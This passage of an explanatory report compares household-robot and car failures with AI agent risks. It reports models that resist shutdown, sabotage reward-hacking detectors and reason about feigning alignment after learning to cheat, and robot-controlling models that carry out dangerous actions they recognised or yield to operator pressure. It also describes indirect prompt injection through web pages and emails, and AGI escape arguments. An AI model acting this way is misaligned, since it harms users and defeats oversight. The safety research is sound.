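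However, the gap exists partly because OWASP wrote its list for software agents and had no reason to include a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. The overlap in the Carnegie Mellon study likewise partly reflects how its researchers built their modes. A list that included "acts on a false picture of its surroundings" would cover that car and an agent that edits the wrong file because it has lost track of which folder it is in. Even with the current list, at least eight of the 44 physical systems fit one of OWASP's risks.

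Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. This might lead them to collect more attacks or label more events as agent failures, but it gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of robot failures that fall outside the OWASP list.

The registry can't show whether more autonomous agents are more dangerous. Among generative systems that took an action, 54 percent of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 percent for assistants. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers who disclosed a flaw or demonstrated an attack, usually without harming anyone.

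### Orders from a television and from a web page

The failure that household devices and capable agents share most closely is accepting orders from someone who isn't allowed to give them. An Echo picks up its owner and the television through the same microphone, so the dollhouse broadcast could pass for an owner's request.

An agent that reads web pages has a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks it to compare the prices of three hotels. The user's request and the hotels' pages go into the language model's input together. If one page contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to forward the user's latest emails to some address, the model may act on the sentence as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues list a case from June 2025 in which researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot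 leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. There was no documented harm to customers, so under the OECD's definitions it was a hazard.

In both cases, the system accepts orders through the same channel as other information and does not reliably check who is giving them. Three differences affect which remedies carry over:

- The presenter didn't intend to control anyone's speaker. Someone who hides instructions in a web page wants the agent to obey and can keep rewriting them until it does.
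- An Echo can ignore the television completely and still do its job, but an agent has to read the hotel's page to find the price. Sometimes it even has to follow instructions there, such as how to fill in the booking form.
- A voice carries some evidence of who is speaking. Text does not, and a page can falsely state that the user has approved a payment. The software around the model does know which text came from the page and can label it, but this helps only if the model reliably treats labelled text as information and not as orders.

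Amazon's acoustic fingerprints therefore wouldn't work for AI agents. They require a recording of the advertisement in advance, and nobody has a copy of every malicious sentence attackers will write. Agents also have no direct equivalent of recognising the owner's voice.

Requiring confirmation carries over much better to AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. No one had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. A required approval would have given an employee the chance to stop it, provided the approval came through a channel that the sender of the request could not fake. Spoken confirmation on an Echo lacks this protection, because a television can also say "yes". Confirmation is also not a complete solution,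 since people who receive many approval requests start accepting them without reading them.

Agent developers could have inferred this weakness from the dollhouse case in 2017, years before most of them had an agent to test. The case adds little now that they have thousands of test cases written specifically for agents.

### Whether cars and language models fail alike

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA safety adviser, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving systems and language models work on the same principles. A language model uses statistics from its training data to guess the next word, while a driving system uses them to guess what is ahead and how to steer. Cummings expects both to behave unpredictably, handle uncertainty badly, and fail when the world no longer matches their training data.

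Her most convincing example is a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said the car had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct laser measurements. This is a robustness failure with a known cause. A coding agent could make the same kind of mistake if it assumed that a program was laid out like most others and disregarded an error message that contradicted this. Giving more weight to direct evidence when it conflicts with an expectation might fix both problems.

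Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason, is a less useful example. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about the problem, but Cummings calls the cause a mystery. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether it also affects language models.

The transport engineer Steven Shladover takes the opposite view in *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He sees "fundamental differences" between language models and automated driving because of the stakes. Driving software can kill passengers and other road users, and human drivers already set a high standard, with roughly one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving in the United States. He concludes that driving software needs explicit safety rules in addition to machine learning.

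The two arguments are compatible. Cummings mostly addresses how the systems fail, and Shladover how often society can let them fail. Two systems could make the same mistake for the same reason even if one needs to be a thousand times more reliable. Shladover's comparison also assumes that language models support desktop and phone apps, but they now have other uses too.

Cummings's argument has its own weakness, because systems that share a statistical method don't necessarily share failures. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", notes that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and strongly opposes letting language models control weapons or nuclear reactors. But much of the variation in a language model's answers comes from software picking each word at random according to the model's probabilities, a step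 that a car's pedestrian detector doesn't need. The two systems are more alike in their sensitivity to small changes in input. Cummings notes that a car can behave differently when the sun is at a different angle, and a language model when a question's words are reordered. Developers of either can test for this by repeating a task with slight variations.

Her 2026 interview also includes a failure unrelated to neural networks themselves. During a power cut in San Francisco in December, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote operators. A company with thousands of agents that pause for human approval could have the same problem if they all paused at once.

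### Language models in household robots

Recent tests have combined the two kinds of system by letting general-purpose language models control robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot on a base from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. Six models had to do household errands, such as finding the bag that contained butter and delivering it. The best model completed 40 percent of its attempts, while people steering the same robot remotely averaged 95 percent. No model noticed that the person it was looking for had moved. Grok 4 announced a delivery and headed back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.

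Some of the robots also drove down the stairs. The vacuums with taped-over sensors fell because they could no longer detect the drop, whereas the language model at first did not take into account that it was controlling a machine with wheels. After the researchers told it this, it avoided stairs, but it later drove off an edge by accident while approaching the stairs to photograph them. A working drop sensor that cuts the motors independently of the software that chose the route might still help in every case.

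These scores are now out of date. Ilie, Freeman and Troy, of Anthropic, found in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate a robot dog by itself because it got stuck trying to connect to it. By October 2026, language models were controlling a pair of robot arms to stack bowls and put caps on pens (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Inspect Robots*). GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier. More capable robots can also do more damage. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra made several unsafe movements, damaging the equipment and ending the test.

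Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested whether models refuse dangerous requests when they control a robot. The requests included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Seven models refused 73 percent of such requests when asked for written instructions, but only 19 percent when moving a simulated robot's grippers. Six of the models were also tested on a real robot with the same controls, and they refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

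The researchers sorted the reasons into four groups. Sometimes a model was unsure what an object was, which could lead it to refuse. Most often it misidentified the object, as when GPT-6 Sol called a doll "a white bag-like object". Better perception would have helped, as it would have helped a vacuum that can't tell dog mess from a floor tile. In other trials, the model identified the object but did not work out the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused every request to do so in text. Stabbing a doll is harmless, but an older household robot could not have failed in this way, because it would not have refused the request in the first place.

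*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) varied the setting more gradually. Each of its eleven laboratory and household tasks combined an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, someone asks for a knife to be moved off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models attempted each task in six settings, from a question about an imaginary robot to full control of a simulated arm. The share of dangerous actions rose from 14 percent in the first setting to 47 percent in the last. In the knife task, models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 single-answer attempts, but in 69 of 120 attempts when they controlled the robot step by step.

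Models had identified the danger beforehand in 73 percent of the episodes that ended in a dangerous action. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour it and mention the gas in its report. A conventional robot vacuum that drives through dog mess may not have detected it, but a better sensor would not have prevented the bleach incident, because the model had already recognized the danger.

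The dollhouse problem also appeared in Alt's test. When a model refused, a simulated operator pushed back, first with a reassurance and then by claiming to be in charge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused to put a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge for chemicals, but gave way after the reassurance in nine of ten attempts. The two GPT models never gave way, but both often declined tasks even when there was a safe way to do them. Alt recommends rules about who may override a robot's refusal and what they must acknowledge first.

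The two studies had different results for the leading commercial models. Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less often when it controlled the robot, while Alt found an increase in dangerous actions only among the three models whose weights anyone can download. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Alt's tasks always included a clue to the danger, and the models used ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour", whereas Sun and colleagues' models controlled the gripper's position. Missing information can't fully explain the difference either, because the models in Sun and colleagues' simulation did not refuse more often when they were told what the objects were.

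Both results are reasons to doubt that findings about behaviour in one setting carry over to another. If a model's behaviour in chat doesn't reliably predict what the same model will do with a robot arm, the behaviour of a robot vacuum, which runs a different kind of software, is an even weaker guide to what a coding agent will do.

Older household records are still useful for describing homes. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that a home keeps changing, that people and animals share it with the robot, and that an object's contents or position can decide whether an action is safe. All of this stays true when the robot's software is replaced, and the robot will still encounter people asleep on the floor and dog mess in the hallway at night.

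An engineer could turn the dog mess incident into a test like Alt's by asking a model to clean the hallway and including the mess in the camera image. The engineer could build the scene from the old record but couldn't use it to predict the result. The model might fail to recognise the mess, recognise it and stop, or recognise it, drive through it, and mention it afterwards in a report.

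## Whether frequent small failures predict rare large ones

Records of minor failures would be most useful to frontier developers if they helped predict serious ones, because developers could then learn about catastrophes without waiting for several to happen. Managers of factories and building sites have tried to use minor accidents this way for nearly a century, with mixed results. Traffic researchers and AI developers have since found methods that work better under some conditions.

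### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published an estimate that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers still cite this ratio, and textbooks usually draw it as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

The ratio alone shows only that major injuries are rarer than minor ones. Using it to predict major injuries requires assuming that accidents of every severity have the same causes and that luck decides how they end. For example, a worker who slips on spilled oil may get dirty overalls, a bruised elbow or a fractured skull. If every accident has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, a factory that halves its accidents will also halve its major injuries. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things...* (2024), a study of construction accidents,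 notes that Heinrich did not present the ratio as causal. But Frank Bird, who refined it in 1966, argued that minor and major accidents have similar causes, and many prevention programmes adopted the idea.

Heinrich's data were weak. He relied on accident reports from supervisors, who generally blamed the workers and did not investigate in detail. An insurer also has little reason to keep complete records of accidents that injured nobody, which make up 300 of the 330 accidents in his ratio.

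Later statistics count against a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. According to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article for safety managers, the US rate of nonfatal workplace injuries fell by 51 percent over 15 years, but the rate of deaths fell by only 25.5 percent. Underreporting may explain part of the gap, because a company can hide a sprained wrist more easily than a death. The two rates could also fall at different speeds if minor and fatal accidents mostly come from different kinds of work.

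In an invented example, a building firm has 1,000 accidents over several years. In 900 of them, someone trips or cuts a finger, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. In the other 100, someone falls from a height or is hit by a vehicle, with a 1 in 100 chance of dying. The firm should expect 0.09 deaths from the trips and cuts, and one from the falls and vehicle accidents. If it halves the trips and cuts, its total accidents fall by 45 percent, but its expected deaths fall by only 4 percent.

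### Do serious injuries have different causes?

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports a study of 1,028 cases from seven multinational companies in industries including mining, shipping and food service. Minor injuries outnumbered serious ones, as Heinrich said, but the ratio varied from company to company. The researchers judged that 21 percent of the cases had killed or seriously injured someone, or realistically could have.

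They then compared the causes of 55 of these dangerous cases with those of 35 cases that could not plausibly have been serious. Failures in life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42 percent of the dangerous cases and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to such rules accounted for 11 percent of the dangerous cases and 74 percent of the others. Part of this difference was inevitable, because life-saving rules exist only for dangerous work.

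The construction study was smaller but more careful. Its researchers removed the outcomes from the records of 38 incidents and asked safety experts which of seven factors had been present. One factor was the lack of a "direct control", meaning a physical safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake. Direct controls were missing in all 13 serious or fatal cases but in one of 13 minor ones. Workers lacked an adequate plan, or had one and did not follow it, in 92 percent of the serious cases and 23 percent of the minor ones. The other five factors, including failing to recognise the hazard and getting too comfortable around it, did not differ significantly.

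The study also compared 12 potentially fatal near misses with the serious injuries and found no significant differences. This supports a common recommendation to study dangerous near misses instead of counting all accidents. However, the researchers defined these near misses as cases with high physical energy and no direct control, so the match on direct controls was guaranteed. With only about a dozen cases in each group, they could also have missed real differences in the other factors.

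Bellamy (2015), as summarised in the construction study, provides evidence on the other side. Among accidents involving the same type of hazard, all the identified causes of fatal accidents also appeared in nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36 percent of fatal explosions but only 13 percent of nonfatal ones. This is compatible with the other two studies, because investigators can learn something about large gas explosions from small ones even if they can't from cut fingers.

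Some researchers still defend the triangle. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* (2019) cites work by Marshall and colleagues that supports it statistically for workplace accidents. But minor and serious accidents could also be correlated because some workplaces are badly managed in general. In that case, an inspector could use the number of cut fingers to decide which factory to visit first, but preventing cuts would not prevent an explosion.

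### The Texas City explosion

The standard counterexample to the triangle is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its investigation as *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Workers restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, most likely when a parked pickup truck backfired. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

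BP's managers relied on the refinery's rate of personal injuries, which was very low. That rate mostly reflects events such as falls, so it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. CSB found that BP's executives had considered intervening but did not, because the rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that its safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

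The injury rate was misleading because the measures that reduce falls don't stop a tower from overflowing. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The fatality record did look bad, though, because three workers had died in accidents at the site in 2004.

Other small failures were warning signs of the explosion. The vent system that released the liquid had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Across the refinery, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. CSB describes the final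 start-up as "more serious in degree but similar in kind" to earlier ones.

Texas City is therefore evidence against using injury counts to predict disasters, but not against learning from small failures. An engineer who had studied the overfilled towers would have had good reason to fit an automatic shut-off, even if minor injuries were rare. The investigation can't establish how reliable this warning was, because the investigators started from an explosion and looked back. Other refineries may have overfilled towers for years without a disaster, and those cases would not have been written up in the same detail.

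### Estimating crashes from near misses

Traffic researchers count near misses and also measure how close each one came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Researchers can divide their observations into blocks, such as an hour each, and record the shortest time to collision in each.

Let Z be minus that shortest time, so that a higher Z is more dangerous and a Z of 0 or more is a crash. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that the highest values in large blocks tend to follow one family of curves under fairly general conditions. This family is the generalised extreme value distribution:

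G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(z) is the probability that Z stays at or below z throughout a block. The location μ sets where the block maxima typically lie, the scale σ sets how much they vary, and the shape ξ sets how quickly extreme values become rarer as they get larger. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)}. The estimated probability of a crash in a block is 1 − G(0).

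Suppose the location is −2 seconds and the scale is 0.4 seconds, so the closest approach in a typical hour is about two seconds from a collision. The point of collision is then (0 + 2)/0.4 = 5 scale units above the location. The result depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Calculation | Chance of a crash per block | Expected hours with a crash in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − exp(−1.5⁻¹⁰) | about 0.017 | 151 |
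| 0 | 1 − exp(−e⁻⁵) | about 0.0067 | 59 |
| −0.1 | 1 − exp(−0.5¹⁰) | about 0.001 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 1 − exp(−0⁵) | 0 | 0 |

With a shape of −0.2, the curve ends at the point of collision, so the model gives crashes a probability of zero. All four curves have the same location and scale, and a researcher with a few days of video could struggle to tell them apart, because the shape has to be estimated mainly from the rarest observations.

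*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method requires neither crash records nor a fixed ratio between near misses and crashes, which is an advantage over Heinrich's triangle. The method estimates the risk on a particular road from how the near misses there vary.

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested an early version in 2006, using right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another arriving there, estimated the number of crashes from the shortest times, and compared the estimates with past crash records. The estimates for seven of the 12 intersections fell within the range that the records supported, which is a moderate success. The researchers observed the intersections only briefly, so their estimates were very uncertain, and crashes are rare enough that the records themselves support a wide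 range.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a related curve to every encounter beyond a chosen threshold, not only the worst in each block, and takes the encounters from simulated traffic. A simulation can supply far more near misses than a camera can, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on how closely it reproduces the way people drive when they are about to crash.

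All these estimates also assume that crashes are a smooth continuation of near misses. This is plausible for alert drivers who misjudge gaps, because a slightly worse misjudgement causes a crash, but less so for drivers who fall asleep. Alert drivers brake as the gap closes, so they tend to avoid a collision, while sleeping drivers do not brake. A researcher could collect thousands of near misses by alert drivers and still underestimate the crashes that sleeping drivers cause.

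### Three recalls of one car

Consumer products can also be used to test whether small failures predict large ones. In January 2025, Xiaomi recalled 30,931 of its SU7 electric cars. China's market regulator said that a software problem could disrupt time synchronisation, which could stop the parking assistance from properly detecting stationary obstacles. This would probably have led to scrapes and low-speed collisions. Xiaomi fixed the problem with a software update.

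On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier near roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. According to data the company released, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on and warned of an obstacle a few seconds before the impact. The driver took over and braked, but the last confirmed speed before the collision was about 97 km/h.

In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations. The fix was again a software update. The regulator did not say that this defect had caused the March crash.

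The January and September recalls had different stated causes, although in both cases a car might not respond properly to something in its way. The January parking fault came from bad timing information, and correcting the timing would not have helped the highway system recognise more situations or warn the driver sooner. Even an engineer who fully understood the January recall could therefore not have deduced the September one from it.

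The difference in speed also matters. At 5 km/h, a car covers less than three metres in two seconds and can stop almost at once. At 116 km/h, it covers about 64 metres in the same time and has more than 500 times as much kinetic energy. The same late detection would dent a bumper at the lower speed and might cause a fatal crash at the higher one. The number of dented bumpers would not show how often the highway system detects obstacles too late, because the low-speed system deals with different obstacles at different distances.

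The first recall could still have justified a broader check. Xiaomi might have asked whether other driving functions used the same timing signal, or why its tests had missed the fault. Such questions can uncover another defect with a different technical cause if the same weak tests missed both. But one recall is little evidence that testing was weak in general, and the public notices don't explain how either defect got past testing.

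A third recall, in August 2026, covered 390,435 Xiaomi SU7s because of their emergency door handles, a defect unrelated to obstacle detection. According to the notice, which 安静文艺范儿 (2026) reprinted in *小米汽车：召回39万台电动汽车*, the mechanical handles inside were close in colour to the trim around them, so people might not find them in time to escape if a severe crash cut the car's low-voltage power.

Xiaomi was one of nine carmakers that together recalled about 4.3 million vehicles in China over emergency door handles (The Straits Times, *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China*, 2026). Tesla accounted for nearly three million of them. Cases of passengers trapped in one company's cars would have been a useful warning to the other eight, whose cars had a similar hazard. For Xiaomi, another company's door-handle failures would have been a better guide to the problem with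 its own handles than its parking fault was.

### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

Developers of language models can use a method similar to the one for traffic. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* treats the probability of a harmful answer as a measure of how close the query comes to causing a failure, much as time to collision measures how close two cars come to crashing.

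The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. This line corresponds to a shape of 0 in the traffic formula.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the score that one query in 100 exceeds is −2.0, and the score that one in 1,000 exceeds is −1.5. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the expected highest score:

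| Number of queries | Expected highest score | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The developer might see no harmful answers during the test but could still forecast that one of the first 100,000 user queries will get a harmful answer about a fifth of the time.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give specific harmful information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence. Over a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the riskiest query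 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method also worked for misaligned choices. The researchers gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular use) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But choosing an answer is a much weaker sign of danger than taking the action, and the test did not check whether one predicts the other.

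All these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on more natural data, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of more than 60.

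Their analysis gives two main reasons for such errors. The line may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, as it would with a positive shape in the traffic formula, or the riskiest inputs may be of a kind too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in normal use will contain about a hundred. No method can forecast the model's response to these prompts if its responses to ordinary ones reveal little about it. The traffic researcher whose data include no sleeping drivers has the same problem.

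Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly made a forecast from a small set of inputs, compared it with the model's worst scores on a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They allowed a score to change only if it became safer, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with hidden traps.

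The result is encouraging because it suggests developers can design systems whose small failures are informative. But the training set had to contain the rare kind of input, so the method doesn't help with dangers nobody thought to include.

Another option is importance sampling, which makes the failures more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, collects its harmful answers, and uses them to estimate how often the original would give such answers. This avoids extrapolating beyond the data, but developers must produce harmful outputs deliberately, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

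### From harmless cheating to sabotage

The forecasting studies estimate how often a known failure will occur. Other experiments test whether one kind of failure leads to a worse kind. Reward hacking is a natural failure to test because models often learn it during training and most individual cases do little damage.

*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), tested this with more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each example, the user described how the answer would be scored, and the answer exploited a flaw in the scoring. A typical trick is to fill a text with the keywords the scorer looks for. The researchers trained several models on these answers and, for comparison, trained others on honest answers to the same tasks.

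The models trained to cheat also cheated on new tasks, and they preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scoring. It wrote about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the training examples had been harmful in these ways.

The researchers called the evidence preliminary, partly because the models had learned to cheat by copying examples. Models normally learn which behaviour earns a reward by trial and error. A model that has copied a thousand cheating answers may simply have picked up the style of an untrustworthy character.

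Anthropic addressed this objection in November 2025 with *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests could run. They then trained the model by trial and error on tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

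At about the point when the model began reward hacking, its scores on all the tests of misalignment got worse. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

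This is stronger evidence than a correlation between minor and major accidents, because the researchers caused the small failure and watched the larger ones follow. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since they chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. The sabotage also caused no damage outside the tests.

The experiment also showed that the number of small failures is not enough to predict how misaligned a model will become. In some training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of attempts, but its final misalignment was 75 to 90 percent lower than without that instruction. A developer who only counted the cheating would have thought the two versions were equally dangerous. The difference seems to depend on whether the model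 learns to treat cheating as something it should not be doing.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern in a later set of experiments. Misalignment rose when reward hacking began, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. Inoculation prompts brought misalignment scores close to those of the models that never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same benefit by training a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief consistently, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

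*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can reduce or increase harmful misalignment, depending on the design of the training environment. A relationship between small and large failures in one training process may therefore not hold in the next, so a developer who relies on it has to keep measuring it.

### When a small failure is a useful warning

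These cases suggest that small failures predict large ones best when both occur in the same system and have the same cause. The shared cause seems to matter more. BP's low injury rate and its explosion occurred at the same refinery, but the measures that prevented falls did not make the tower safer. The nine carmakers made different cars, but passengers could be trapped in them for the same reason, so a passenger trapped in one was a warning about the others.

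Using data from the same system matters more when the goal is a numerical estimate. Near misses at a busy junction can be used to estimate crashes there, but the estimate may not apply to another junction with different sight lines and faster traffic. Likewise, a forecast for one language model depends on how that model's risk scores are distributed, which training can change.

Household records can help predict rare, large failures only within narrow limits. A vacuum manufacturer that logs how close its robots come to the edge of a staircase could use extreme value theory to estimate how many will fall. A carmaker could use the same method to estimate how many self-parking cars will hit a post, based on how far from it they usually stop. If the software would miss a small child for the same reason that it misses a low post, the carmaker might even be able to use these logs to identify the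 danger before anyone was hurt.

Public records rarely include the near-miss data needed for this calculation. Owners complain when a robot falls down the stairs, but not when it stops two centimetres from the edge. NHTSA's file on Smart Summon lists crashes that injured no one, but it gives no distances for the many sessions in which a car stopped just in time. With only crash data, researchers must use a bound such as 3/n, which doesn't account for how close the system came to injuring someone.

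Most household robot records meet neither part of the condition for frontier AI. A robot vacuum and a coding agent are different systems, and the vacuum has no training process in which harmless cheating could turn into sabotage. If complaints about robot vacuums soiling carpets doubled, the developer of a coding agent would have no reason to expect more deleted databases.

The exception is a household robot that runs on a frontier model. If it puts a knife in a toy box, the model's developer should want to know, because the same model writes code and handles email elsewhere. The developer would need to find out whether the cause was specific to the robot, such as a blurred camera image, or whether the model had recognised the danger and carried on. Only the second would be a reason to check how the model responds to dangers it recognises in its other work. The number of such incidents would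 still be a poor basis for forecasting catastrophic failures, because household requests are unlikely to include the rare inputs that could lead a coding agent to cause one.

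## The argument that catastrophic failures differ in kind

Some AI safety researchers would see no point in searching records of household robot incidents for warnings of an AI catastrophe, even if the records were complete. In their view, a catastrophe would come from abilities that no robot vacuum has, so the records can't contain even a small version of one.

### Four premises

The argument can be set out in four premises:

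1. A catastrophe caused by AI would come from certain capacities: planning far ahead, concealing actions from people, and gaining resources such as money, computers or access to other systems.
2. Household devices lack these capacities.
3. Failures that depend on a capacity leave no trace in the records of systems without it.
4. The first such failure may be unrecoverable, so learning from incidents comes too late.

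*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an earlier paper that compares narrow AI, built for one kind of task, with artificial general intelligence (AGI). That earlier paper puts safety failures in narrow AI on a level with ordinary cybersecurity failures, "but for AGI it is fundamentally different." Williams and Yampolskiy write that the AI of 2021 could do harm only through the power people put directly in its control, but they expect AGI to be able to hide its goals and try to escape confinement.

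The claim about records seems to follow almost automatically. A register of bicycle accidents contains no engine fires, however carefully someone keeps it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, is the best-known source for the claim that people could not recover from a catastrophic AI failure. In the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough that its failure could kill everyone. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but nobody would survive this failure to try again.

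A robot vacuum is low-stakes under Paul Christiano's definition, which Buhl and colleagues adopted, because its maker can retrain or repair it before a few bad decisions add up to much damage. Yudkowsky is concerned about systems that can't be corrected in time.

### Disasters from ordinary faults

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that ordinary faults can cause disasters in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where the parts affect each other in ways the operators can't easily foresee. The other is tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow thought any system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident, even without a major fault in any single part.

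Williams and Yampolskiy, who build on Perrow's theory, give examples of each combination:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams, rail transport |
| Complex interactions | Universities, military expeditions | Chemical plants, nuclear power, space missions |

A stalled robot in a family's hallway is an obstacle that people step over, but a stalled delivery robot in an automated hospital might block the lift and hold up blood for an operating theatre. The scheduling software might then respond by sending more robots into the same corridor. A patient could die without any of these machines planning far ahead or concealing anything.

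The explosion at Texas City also began with ordinary faults, including an instrument that gave a false reading. An AI system that runs a refinery or a power grid could therefore cause a disaster without any of the capacities in the argument, so the first premise is too narrow.

Some accident researchers dispute Perrow's theory. High reliability theorists point out that some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, thanks to constant training, backup systems and a culture of vigilance. An accident that is inevitable in theory may also not happen while the system is in use. But a good safety record can make people complacent. Staff slowly depart from written procedures while nothing goes wrong, then have to work together exactly as those procedures say in an emergency.

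Defenders of the argument can reply that a normal accident has natural limits. A refinery fire goes out when the fuel has burned, and it doesn't adapt to firefighters' efforts to put it out. A system that plans could keep pursuing its goal and work around people's attempts to stop it. This is a good reason to think that the very worst catastrophes, such as human extinction, would depend on these capacities, but it doesn't apply to a blackout or a chemical leak that kills thousands.

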